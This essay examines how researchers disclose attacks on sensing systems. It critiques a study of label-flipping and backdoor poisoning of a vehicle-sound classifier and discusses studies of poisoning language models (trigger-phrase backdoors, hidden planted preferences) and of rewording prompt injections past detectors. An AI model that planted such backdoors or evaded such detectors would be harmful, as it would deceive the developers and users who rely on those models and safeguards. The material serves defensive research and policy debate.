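# Disclosure norms for attack research on sensing systems: measuring known attacks and publishing new ones

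## How security flaws are disclosed and how sensors are attacked

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish after finding a security flaw, whom they tell beforehand and how long they wait before publishing. Computer security researchers worked out their norms over several decades of argument about software. Researchers who find flaws in sensing systems face the same decisions in a less familiar setting. A sensing system is a sensor together with the software, often a trained model, that turns the sensor's signal into a decision. Examples are a roadside microphone with a program that tells trucks from cars by their sound, and a self-driving car's cameras with their object-recognition software.

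Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way to make the roadside system count heavy trucks as cars. Publishing the method would warn the operator of a bridge with a weight limit, but it would also show drivers of overloaded trucks how to avoid detection. Telling the maker first may lead to a repair or only to delay. Keeping the method secret gives no protection against an attacker who has already worked it out. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, describes disclosure as a loop in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". People disagree about what the answers should be before that point.

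### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

Under private disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw only to the people who could fix it and never publishes it. Attackers learn nothing from the report, but the maker loses little by ignoring it, and an unfixed flaw remains for someone else to find. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes all the details at once. This pressures the maker to fix the flaw quickly, because its customers can read the details too, but attackers can use them until the flaw is fixed.

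Coordinated disclosure, which many researchers still call responsible disclosure, lies between these. The researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay, so the maker has time to act before publication but can't ignore the report indefinitely. In *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, Koch, Hartung and colleagues describe the incentives similarly and call coordinated disclosure the accepted standard in academic security research. Of the 23 security papers they sampled from 2018 to 2025, 16 reported telling every affected party. The sample is small and they picked it partly by keyword, but the result is consistent with coordinated disclosure being the standard.

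Supporters of full disclosure and supporters of coordinated disclosure both say their approach makes users safer. In a post on its security blog, Google (2010) saw no consensus on who was right. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that users are better off if a patch exists before the details are public. Supporters of full disclosure argue that attackers may already be using the flaw, so telling users about it lets them protect themselves immediately, and public pressure makes manufacturers fix it faster.

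Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, describes the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw, grows as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that people can run without understanding it. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero, since many machines don't get the patch. Schneier calls the area under this curve the window of exposure. Advocates of secrecy try to shrink it by limiting how many people know about the flaw, and advocates of publication try to shrink it by forcing the patch to arrive sooner, but both assume there will be a patch.

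### From quiet reports to fixed deadlines

Secrecy was the early norm. CERT/CC began work in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. CERT/CC checked reports of flaws, alerted the makers, and published once a fix existed. According to Schneier, this arrangement gave makers no urgency, so they left flaws unfixed for years, and some threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 out of frustration with this. The list's policy was to publish flaws whether or not the maker had responded, and by February 2000 it had more than 40,000 subscribers.

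CERT/CC changed its policy that autumn. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. The centre could publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as active attacks, especially serious threats, or flaws that could be fixed only by changing an established standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline with the same exceptions.

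In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the open publication of flaws as "information anarchy". Schneier's essay was a reply to Culp and a qualified defence of full disclosure. Schneier wanted researchers to give makers a few weeks' notice, and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix the flaws and exploiting them would do serious harm. Quite a few sensors would also fall under that exception.

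Coordination came to cover two practices, which differ in who sets the publication date. For over a decade, Google's security researchers let the maker decide when publication was safe. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, reports that under that arrangement many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore adopted a fixed deadline of 90 days.

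As of December 2026, Project Zero publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. This delay will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets, from January 2027, of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero is changing its policy because language models now help attackers find flaws, and work out an attack from a published patch, so quickly that a long wait protects users much less than it did. Some organisations have avoided fixed deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), for example, left timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that more complex flaws may need longer collaboration.

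### Where attacks enter a sensing system

When a truck passes a roadside microphone, changes in air pressure move a membrane, and a transducer turns the movement into a weak voltage. Amplifiers and filters clean up the voltage, and a converter turns it into numbers. A model trained on labelled recordings then assigns those numbers to a category, such as "truck" or "car". A person or an automatic rule acts on the category, perhaps by switching on a warning sign. An attacker can interfere at several points along this path, and the point of attack matters for disclosure because it affects who could repair the damage.

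In a spoofing attack, the attacker feeds a sensor a false physical signal so that it produces readings of something that isn't there. For instance, an attacker can aim a laser at a small microphone and vary the beam's brightness to follow the waveform of a spoken command. The light produces heat, which causes movement that the microphone converts into a voltage, so the system records a voice even though the room is silent.

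In *SoK*, a survey of flaws in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call responses like this out-of-band, meaning outside what the designers intended. A sensor may respond to the kind of signal it measures but at an unintended strength or frequency, as when a microphone for audible sound picks up ultrasound. It may also respond to a different kind of signal, as with the laser. Xiao and colleagues trace both responses to physical imperfections in the sensor's parts. They also note that many demonstrations come from laboratories and that some studies question how practical the attacks are in real conditions. An attacker can also spoof a sensor with the kind of signal it was designed to measure. A LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so false pulses can make an obstacle appear on an empty road.

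In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what a trained model is shown, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The camera records the sign and the sticker accurately, but the model labels it a speed limit sign. Xiao and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey because the attacks exploit no flaw in the sensor. Replacing the camera might not help, because the weakness lies in what the model learned.

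Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model fails in a way the attacker chose. The simplest version, label flipping, changes only the labels, so that recordings of trucks are marked as cars, for example. A more elaborate version plants a backdoor trigger, a pattern such as a short tone, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in its input. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound, gives the example of a heavy vehicle that enters a weight-restricted zone and is classified as a passenger car. Standard tests may not trigger the failure, so an operator might accept the model without noticing it.

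The manufacturer of the microphone might be able to do something about spoofing, while evasion is mainly a problem for whoever trained the model. The person best placed to help with poisoning may be someone who collected or labelled the recordings and has never dealt with the sensor's maker.

### Why the software model fits badly

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* lists the steps that coordinated disclosure is meant to ensure: someone finds the flaw, someone patches the code or changes a configuration, and the patch reaches the systems in use. Deadlines suit this process because they put pressure on a maker who could ship a patch but hasn't.

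A software patch may not be able to fix a weakness in a sensing system. A learned weakness comes from the large set of numbers that training produced, so a programmer can't remove it by correcting a line of code. The maker can retrain the model, but the new model may have the same weakness, and after a poisoning attack the maker would first need to find the corrupt examples. Spoofing may exploit a physical property of the sensor. Software can filter out some false signals, but it can't change how a microphone's membrane responds to light.

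Sensors also stay in the field for years. A phone can install an update overnight, but a technician may have to visit a sensor on a bridge to update it, and the owner may have no budget for the visit. Project Zero acknowledges that older designs and processes can make timely fixes very difficult for hardware makers, but it still applies its deadlines to hardware, with rare exceptions. One exception was Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor chips, which it waited 216 days to publish. Silvanovich expects to grant more such exceptions but urges all makers to plan how they would respond to sudden publication, including with measures other than a patch, because nobody can guarantee that defenders will find a flaw first. That advice seems at least as relevant to sensors that can't be patched, although it is less clear what the plan would be.

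It can also be hard to decide whom to tell. Several makers may buy the same microphone, train on the same public recordings or start from the same published model, and so share a weakness. Koch and colleagues divide the possible recipients of a software report into component suppliers, developers, platforms that distribute the product, and public authorities, and note that finding and reaching them all is difficult even for ordinary software. For the roadside system, the recipients might include the microphone's manufacturer, the firm that trained the classifier and the road authority that operates it. Telling more parties also carries risk, as Project Zero has seen more leaks and slower patches when makers shared its reports with third parties before publication.

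Software policies leave some room for such cases. Anthropic aims to inform every affected maintainer before it publishes a weakness that many projects share. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company will also agree on separate timelines with makers of software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure. These are exceptions to rules that assume a quick patch. For sensing systems, these exceptions may be the norm, though how often a warning leads to a repair has to be measured.

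### Known attacks, new attacks and the choice between them

An attack primitive is a basic technique that people can use to build attacks on many systems. One example is using modulated light to produce a signal in a microphone, which works on many products. Koch and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a new class of flaw from using a known class to build a new attack. Their example of a new class is the side-channel attack, which recovers secrets from physical by-products such as a device's power use. Other researchers later used a side channel to take over internet-connected light bulbs.

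A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it. A known attack is one whose method is already public, even if no one has tried it on the system in question. Poisoning is a known attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* cites earlier work on it in image classification, language processing and speech recognition, but describes vehicle sounds as comparatively neglected. The two definitions overlap when a public method works on a product whose maker does not know it is vulnerable, and researchers disagree about whether to call that result known.

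A measurement study reports how effective existing attacks are against a given system and does not propose new ones. Its main result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test examples in which the attack has the intended effect. Researchers may release artifacts (code, data, models or hardware plans) with the paper, and these can matter more to an attacker than the success rate.

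There are roughly three views about what researchers owe before they publish. One is that researchers may publish a measurement study without warning anyone, because it gives attackers no new method. Another is that makers and operators should hear first even when the attack is old, because they may not know how it affects their own systems. A third view concerns new attack methods and puts more weight on content than on timing. It is that researchers should publish the finding but withhold the parts that would make the attack easy to repeat.

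## A study that measured known poisoning attacks on a vehicle sound classifier

Harrison Dahme, chief technology officer of the venture capital firm Hack VC, published the preprint *Poisoned Acoustics* in February 2026. Dahme trained a small model to recognise vehicles by sound, then changed a few dozen training labels and found that the retrained model classified nearly every truck as a car. The paper's short disclosure statement gives reasons for publishing everything and does not mention notifying anyone in advance. The strength of those reasons depends on what Dahme measured, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile.

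### The recordings and the model

The recordings come from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), a public collection of traffic sounds from 20 collection points in Melbourne, sorted into six vehicle types. Its licence lets anyone reuse them with credit. Dahme kept only the clips that contained a single vehicle. These number about 9,600, with about 8,100 cars (about 84%), 600 trams, 260 trucks (about 2.7%), 260 buses, 250 motorcycles and 220 bicycles.

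Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image that shows loudness as brightness, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A compact convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, learned to sort the spectrograms into the six classes. When trained on correct labels, it classified 87.6% of the test clips correctly. This is a modest result, because labeling every clip "car" would score about 84% on the same mix of vehicles.

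### Flipping truck labels

The attacker in *Poisoned Acoustics* can write to the files or code used in training. The attacker might be an insider, a compromised firm that labels recordings, or someone who tampers with data on its way from a supplier. A truck driver at the roadside would not have this access. The attacker wants the model to classify trucks as cars while its overall accuracy stays high enough that nobody investigates.

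In the main experiment, Dahme relabelled randomly chosen truck clips in the training data as cars. This technique, called label flipping, is old. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites label-flipping attacks from 2011 on support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier, and notes that flipping leaves no strange-looking artifacts in the data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes label flipping as well known and uses it in much the same form, relabelling examples of one chosen class as another.

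Dahme trained three models at each of three poisoning rates. The three models at each rate had different random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. To measure the attack success rate, Dahme counted the unaltered test trucks that the poisoned model classified as cars. The second column below is calculated from Dahme's figures, and the other columns are Dahme's own.

| Labels flipped | Share of the roughly 182 training trucks | Overall accuracy | Trucks called cars (95% confidence interval) |
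|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

Dahme gives the three rates as 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the data. The lowest rate worked as well as the highest, so the experiment doesn't show how few flips would be enough. Dahme therefore treats 0.5% only as an upper limit on the minimum rate needed.

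### Why overall accuracy can hide a lost class

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by class size. Suppose class 1 makes up a share β₁ of the test clips and the model gets a fraction a₁ of them right, and so on for the other classes. Then:

overall accuracy = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₆a₆

Now suppose an attack lowers the model's accuracy on trucks from a to a′ and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy falls by β(a − a′), where β is the trucks' share. Since a can't be more than 1 and a′ can't be less than 0, the fall can't be more than β. This is the bound that Dahme proves in *Poisoned Acoustics*. For trucks, at 2.7% of the data, a model that got every truck right before the attack and none afterwards would lose 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. (Dahme rounds the trucks' share up to 3% and puts the loss from the actual attack at 2.9 points.)

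Dahme writes that the bound holds for any model and any attack method, but it holds only if the attack doesn't harm the other classes, a condition Dahme doesn't state. If the poisoned model also began to misclassify buses as cars, the loss could reach 5.4 points. Dahme also makes a smaller error by defining β as the class's share of the training data instead of the test data. If an operator tested the model on equal numbers of all six classes, failing on trucks alone could lower overall accuracy by almost 17 points, which the operator would probably notice.

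With those corrections the bound holds, but it only limits the size of the fall and doesn't prove that nobody could detect it. Dahme says a fall of 2.9 points would be smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation. The test set probably had about 1,440 clips (an inference explained below), so chance in the selection of clips would move an accuracy of 87.6% by about 1.7 points either way. An operator with a clean model for comparison might well notice a drop of 2.6 points. An operator who had only ever seen the poisoned model, which is probably the more common situation, would have little reason to find an accuracy of about 85% low. The bound is a useful warning for that situation.

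Checking accuracy class by class exposes the attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* defines class recall as the percentage of a class's test examples that the model labels correctly. If a model calls 95.7% of trucks cars, its recall for trucks is at most 4.3%, which is far too low for guarding a weight-restricted bridge. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that victims may notice label flipping through abnormal test errors, though only after they have used the computing time. Dahme's abstract calls the failure undetectable, which is odd because Dahme's own table of defences lists per-class checks as catching label flipping.

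A per-class check needs correct test labels. Dahme's attacker can alter the files that divide the clips between training and testing, so might also be able to relabel or remove truck clips in the test set. An operator would be safer with a set of test recordings that the people supplying the training data can't change.

### Figures that don't fit together

The last row of the table can't be right as described, because it requires 192 flipped trucks and the training data contained only about 182. Dahme may have flipped all 182, taken some trucks from outside the training set, or calculated 192 as 2% of 9,600 without counting the trucks that were flipped.

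The 48 flipped labels are 0.5% of all 9,600 clips, but some of those clips were for testing. Since 182 is 70% of 260, the training set probably held about 6,700 clips, and 48 flips would be 0.7% of that. That would be below the 1% in the paper's title but above the abstract's figure of less than 0.5% of the training labels.

The test set seems to have been very small, with only 39 trucks. Dahme reports a success rate of 94.87% for a second attack, described below, which matches 37 out of 39. Thirty-nine is also 15% of 260, and 15% is a common share to set aside for testing. The label-flipping results fit the same number. Three runs on 39 trucks give 117 decisions, and 112 of 117 is 95.7%, while 111 of 117 is 94.9%. The confidence intervals also match if Dahme calculated them from the spread between the three runs. With 48 flips, for example, the three models would have classified 36, 38 and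 38 of the 39 trucks as cars. Dahme doesn't give the size of the test set, so this is an inference, but all of these figures are unlikely to match by chance.

A test on 39 trucks is enough to show that the poisoned model usually fails, but too small to support a figure as precise as "95.7%". For a single run with 37 failures out of 39, a standard confidence interval for the failure rate is about 83% to 99%.

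The unchanged overall accuracy with 48 flips is harder to explain. Dahme reports 87.6% both before and after, but if about 37 of the 39 test trucks went from right to wrong, accuracy should have dropped by 2.6 points, to about 85%. The bound allows a fall of zero only if the clean model was getting few trucks right or if some other class improved.

The poisoned model may have done better on cars. The clean model may often have mistaken cars for trucks, and a poisoned model that hardly ever predicts "truck" would almost never make that mistake. If it correctly classified about 37 cars that the clean model got wrong, about 3% of the cars in the test set, the gains would cancel the losses.

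The other possibility is that the clean model never recognised trucks well, so the attack had little accuracy to reduce. *Automatic Detection of Vehicles based on Sound*, a University of Agder student project on the same recordings, gives this slight support. It describes how a naive model trained on such unbalanced data soon learns to favour the large classes and ignore the rest. The student used a training objective designed to counter the imbalance, while Dahme used a standard one and reports no such adjustment. Overall accuracy was also only three or four points above that of always answering "car", which makes good performance on the rare classes unlikely.

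The main evidence against this explanation is the first row of the table, where Dahme reports that the clean model classified about 0% of trucks as cars. If that is right, a clean model that was bad at recognizing trucks must have mistaken them for something else, perhaps buses, which would be surprising when 84% of the clips are cars. But the figure is only approximate, while Dahme gives an exact rate and an interval for every other row.

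It is also suspicious that flipping more labels made no difference. With 48 flips, the training data still had about 134 correctly labelled trucks, nearly three for every mislabelled one and not far short of the roughly 154 bicycles the model had to learn from. A model that could clearly tell trucks from cars should still have recognised many trucks, yet it did no better than when Dahme flipped all or nearly all of the truck labels. Together, these oddities make poor recognition of trucks in the clean model the likelier explanation, though they don't prove it. If that explanation is correct, the flipped labels caused much less of the failure than a reader would assume from the 95.7% figure.

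Dahme could largely settle the question by publishing the clean model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each answer for each true class. Training a model with 48 trucks removed instead of relabelled would also help, because it would separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of fewer trucks. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of training trucks partly explains the high success rate, and that other model designs might give different results.

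The claim of "complete stealth" also needs qualifying. Dahme calls overall accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the clean model's at all three rates, but reports no statistical test and no intervals for accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points at the highest rate. The attack succeeded no more often at that rate than with 48 flips, so misclassifying trucks as cars can't account for the further drop in accuracy.

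### A backdoor whose trigger did nothing

For the second attack, Dahme flipped the labels of 48 trucks and added a bright 12-by-12-pixel square to the corner of each one's spectrogram. A working backdoor would have affected only trucks with the square. *Poisoned Acoustics* reports that the model misclassified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the square. Its overall accuracy was 87.44%. The square had no effect, so the attack amounted to label flipping.

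Dahme calls this "trigger-dominance collapse" and argues that, with 26% of the training trucks poisoned, too few clean ones were left for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. The 134 correctly labelled trucks count against this explanation as well. A model that was already bad at trucks would also have failed equally often with and without the square. Dahme presents the collapse as depending on how rare the class is, but tested only one class at one poisoning rate. Running the same attack on trams, which had more than twice as many clips, would have been an informative comparison and might at least have shown whether the square can work as a trigger in this model.

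The trigger also existed only in the picture. Dahme describes it as a brief high-frequency artifact that would be inaudible in practice, but reports no test of playing it through a loudspeaker to a microphone. If each pixel stands for one time step and one frequency band, the square covers about an eighth of a second of sound between roughly 6 and 8 kilohertz, which people can hear. To set off the backdoor from the street, an attacker would have to make a sound loud enough to appear as a bright patch, and a pedestrian might notice it.

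Dahme's table of defences lists per-class checks as missing the backdoor. That is correct for a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary input. But the model with this backdoor misclassified 94.87% of ordinary trucks, which implies that a per-class check would catch it in the first round of testing.

### Signed training data as a defence

Dahme's main proposal is to protect the training files with cryptography. A program computes a hash from each clip's identifier, label, audio and spectrogram. A hash is a short string that changes if any part of its input changes. The program then builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, and combining the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole dataset. Whoever prepared the data signs this final hash. Before training starts, the software recomputes the final hash and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. Flipping even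 one label after signing would cause a mismatch.

A signature check can't detect labels that were wrong before the file was signed. Dahme counts a compromised labelling firm among the possible attackers, and such a firm could flip 48 labels and then sign the file. Every later signature check would succeed because the file hadn't changed since. *Poisoned Acoustics* concludes that only cryptographic defences of this kind are reliable. That seems wrong, since a per-class check on trusted test recordings would catch this attack. Dahme does recommend per-class checks, but ranks them below the cryptography.

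Dahme writes that no single measure catches both attacks, but the table of defences lists two as catching both: hashes of the spectrogram files and signatures on every stage of the process. The entry for spectrogram hashes is also doubtful, because label flipping doesn't change the spectrograms, so a hash of the spectrogram file alone would stay the same.

Methods that examine the training data itself might find wrong labels even in data with a valid signature. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes a way to detect suspicious training examples and relabel them. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who mislabels spoken commands and adds a trigger to them. Its defence groups recordings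 by features that a model learned without using the labels. Dahme tested neither approach, and it isn't obvious how well they would work when a quarter of a small class is mislabelled. For the cryptographic defence, Dahme reports only that the software prints an error and stops when it encounters a poisoned file.

### The disclosure statement, clause by clause

The three-sentence disclosure statement in *Poisoned Acoustics* begins with the argument that the dataset, model design and poisoning method are already public or easy to reproduce from public parts. This is largely true. Anyone can download the recordings, the network is ordinary, and the attack consists of changing a word in some rows of a file. However, the reference for the dataset is wrong. Dahme credits it to R. Aucouturier and others under a title that doesn't match the one on Parineh's record. A reader could still find the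 recordings by searching for the dataset's name.

Dahme then says that the paper discloses no "novel zero-day attack primitives". The phrase combines two claims, that the technique is not new and that the paper reveals no unknown flaw.

The claim that the techniques were already known is correct. Label flipping and backdoor triggers were both in the literature, as was the idea of making such attacks hard to notice. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had described label flips that target one class without aiming to reduce overall accuracy much. Earlier work on speech recognition includes a targeted poisoning attack, *VenoMave* (2020).

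The claim about unknown flaws holds for a different reason, which the statement omits. Dahme attacked only Dahme's own model, trained on an altered copy of public data, and touched no operator's live system. The study therefore demonstrated no flaw in anyone's product, and there was no obvious maker to warn. People are designing such products, however. For example, *Low-Cost Acoustic Sensing Framework for Multivehicle Detection in Complex Urban Traffic* (Parineh, Sarvi and Baglooe, 2026) presents a system meant for roadside microphones on noisy streets where several vehicles pass at once. Dahme's results come from one small network and clips of single vehicles, so they are weak evidence of how that system would behave if someone poisoned its training data.

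According to the next clause, the paper contributes measurements of known types of attack in a neglected field and proposes concrete mitigations. This describes the experiments accurately, and the mitigations are concrete, though less complete than Dahme suggests. The rest of the paper is more ambitious. Dahme presents the collapse of the trigger as a previously undocumented effect, but it is debatable whether that makes it a new attack finding.

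Dahme also names four other kinds of sensor with the same weakness (thermal cameras, radio receivers that identify transmitters, radar and LiDAR) and sketches how an attacker might exploit it, for example by relabelling pedestrians as background in a thermal camera's training data. Dahme ran no experiments on these sensors. The bound is arithmetic, so it would apply to them wherever its conditions hold. But it can't show whether flipping a small share of the labels would make a model miss pedestrians. Testing that would require running the attack on real thermal data.

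The statement ends by saying the full code is available in a companion repository. The paper names one file in it but gives no address, and searches in December 2026 found no public copy. The lack of public code is unlikely to hold back an attacker, who could write the label-flipping code in a few lines. It is more of an obstacle to readers trying to find out how many labels Dahme actually changed in the 192-flip runs, or how many trucks the clean model recognised.

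## The view that measurements of known attacks can be published without notice

Other researchers make Dahme's case for publishing without notice at more length. They don't deny that attackers read papers, but they argue that when an attack is already known, delaying publication often keeps nothing secret, and there is often no single maker who could use the time for a repair.

### Why waiting may protect nobody

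An attacker can try a published method on a system without waiting for someone to measure its success rate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) makes this point about software that screens text for attacks on language models. It argues that a motivated attacker "could rediscover paraphrase-based evasion with modest effort", whereas defenders had no standard way to measure how badly the software fails. If that is right, withholding such measurements mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

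There may also be no particular firm to notify. Label flipping works because people train models on labels they haven't checked, not because of a flaw in one firm's product. Dahme could have written to every firm that trains sound classifiers, but that would have been almost the same as publishing. Even CERT/CC once published a note about a weakness common to many trained classifiers without notifying vendors first.

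*Nothing Breaks* (2026) studies AI software that passes a server's instructions on to a language model. It does not count reporting this behaviour as disclosing a vulnerability, because the software's documentation describes the behaviour and the relevant specification recommends it. It limits this argument by committing to notify the maintainers before claiming that any named product is exploitable.

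The argument about numbers seems to me the strongest for sensing systems, because published attacks can look worse than they are. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or vehicle positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, the common practice of combining several sensors. With fusion, a camera may still detect a car that an attacker has hidden from the LiDAR.

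The survey gives other reasons for doubt. For example, some attacks target a neural network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, but Baidu's Apollo driving software uses that network only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An operator with a limited budget needs to know about such limits, and can learn about them only from measurements on realistic systems. Some of those measurements will be reassuring, and it is hard to see whom delaying their publication would protect.

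Finally, other people must be able to repeat the result. *SentryBus* (2026), a study of tampering with the connection between a sensor and its processor, promises to release raw recordings, firmware and analysis scripts so that outsiders can check the measuring equipment before they interpret the results. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) measured AI systems' ability to exploit flaws that were not yet public, and withheld the targets and exploit instructions while disclosure was pending. It acknowledges that this limits independent attempts to rerun the work. Withholding this material was reasonable for flaws that makers hadn't fixed, but may bring very little benefit for a known attack such as Dahme's.

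### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, had to decide whether to publish a measurement that made an old attack look easier. Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, and anyone can put text on the web. Earlier research on poisoning this text had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

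They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models in total.

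The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. This failure is fairly harmless, and the researchers could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) of its outputs. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of all four sizes, while 100 documents did not reliably work at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

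Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, which they planted during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller set of examples), made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the researchers did not test whether the backdoors planted in the web text would survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release.

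The gibberish attack came from research published in 2024, so the method was not new. The new finding was that poisoning the largest model took fewer documents than an attacker might have expected, which was bad for defenders. An attacker who assumed that the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data would have expected the largest model to need over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

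Souly and colleagues acknowledge that publishing could make malicious people more likely to try such attacks. Some people do want to, such as those behind Poison Fountain, a project described by Futurism in January 2026 that aims to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned text. Souly and colleagues say they published anyway because the attacks were already in the literature, they had not shown an attack working through to a finished product, and they released no code or data likely to help an attacker. They also did not want defenders to be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a similar reason, that the results should prompt others to protect their models.

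Anthropic also believes that attackers' main difficulty was getting any text into a training set at all, so knowing how many documents they need helps them only a little. But in the same post it calls 250 documents trivial to create compared with millions, and says this makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". These claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the number matters mainly to attackers who can get text into a training set. If so, the added risk depends on how many such attackers there are, which the post doesn't estimate.

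Anthropic and Souly and colleagues also argue that poisoning favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Draganov, Dur and colleagues planted preferences in language models, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, using innocent-looking fine-tuning data. Filters given a full description of the attack still caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Inspecting the trained model worked better. Asking it directly about its loyalties raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack, compared with 30% for a clean model, but was much less reliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

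Draganov and colleagues also found that their attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Two thousand poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to other kinds of poisoning. This supports publishing measurements, since defenders evidently need a separate one for each attack, but it also means that a single striking number can mislead them.

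### Three disclosure statements compared

*Phantom Transfer*, *Confidently Wrong* and the survey of vehicle attacks all justify open publication, but they differ in what they release and who receives notice.

| Work | What is new | Released | Withheld | Notice to makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draganov and colleagues | A way to poison fine-tuning data | Code, four poisoned datasets, a model trained to detect the poison | Models with working backdoors | None mentioned in the release statement |
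| Biswas | An automatic rewriter that gets attacks past detectors | Code, data and the rewriter's settings | Nothing specified | Publication itself |
| Zhang, Luo and colleagues | 12 "overlooked" attack routes, three of them tried on recorded or simulated data | Diagrams of attacks, code for the demonstrations | Code and details for physical attacks on sensors | Promised if later work finds flaws in deployed systems |

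Draganov and colleagues present their attack as new, so they can't argue that it was already known. They give three reasons for releasing the poisoned datasets to everyone: the paper has already disclosed how the attack works, defenders benefit from reproducing it, and the attack is so simple that making people apply for access would give no meaningful protection.

The last reason is partly convincing. Anyone who can follow the paper can make similar data, so an application form would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. But this reason assumes the paper is already out, so it can't justify publication. For that, they cite the benefit of showing defenders which protections fail. It is also unclear why they withheld the backdoored models. They report that training one of the open models takes about an hour on a single high-end processor, so withholding the backdoored versions doesn't protect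 much either.

Biswas tested three free, downloadable detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. When the detectors missed an attack, they rated the text as almost certainly safe. Biswas then built a program to reword attacks. With rewording, the share of attacks that one detector missed rose from 59% to 99%, and the share that another missed rose from 65% to 87%. Many reworded attacks no longer worked on the language model, but about one in six both got past the detector and worked.

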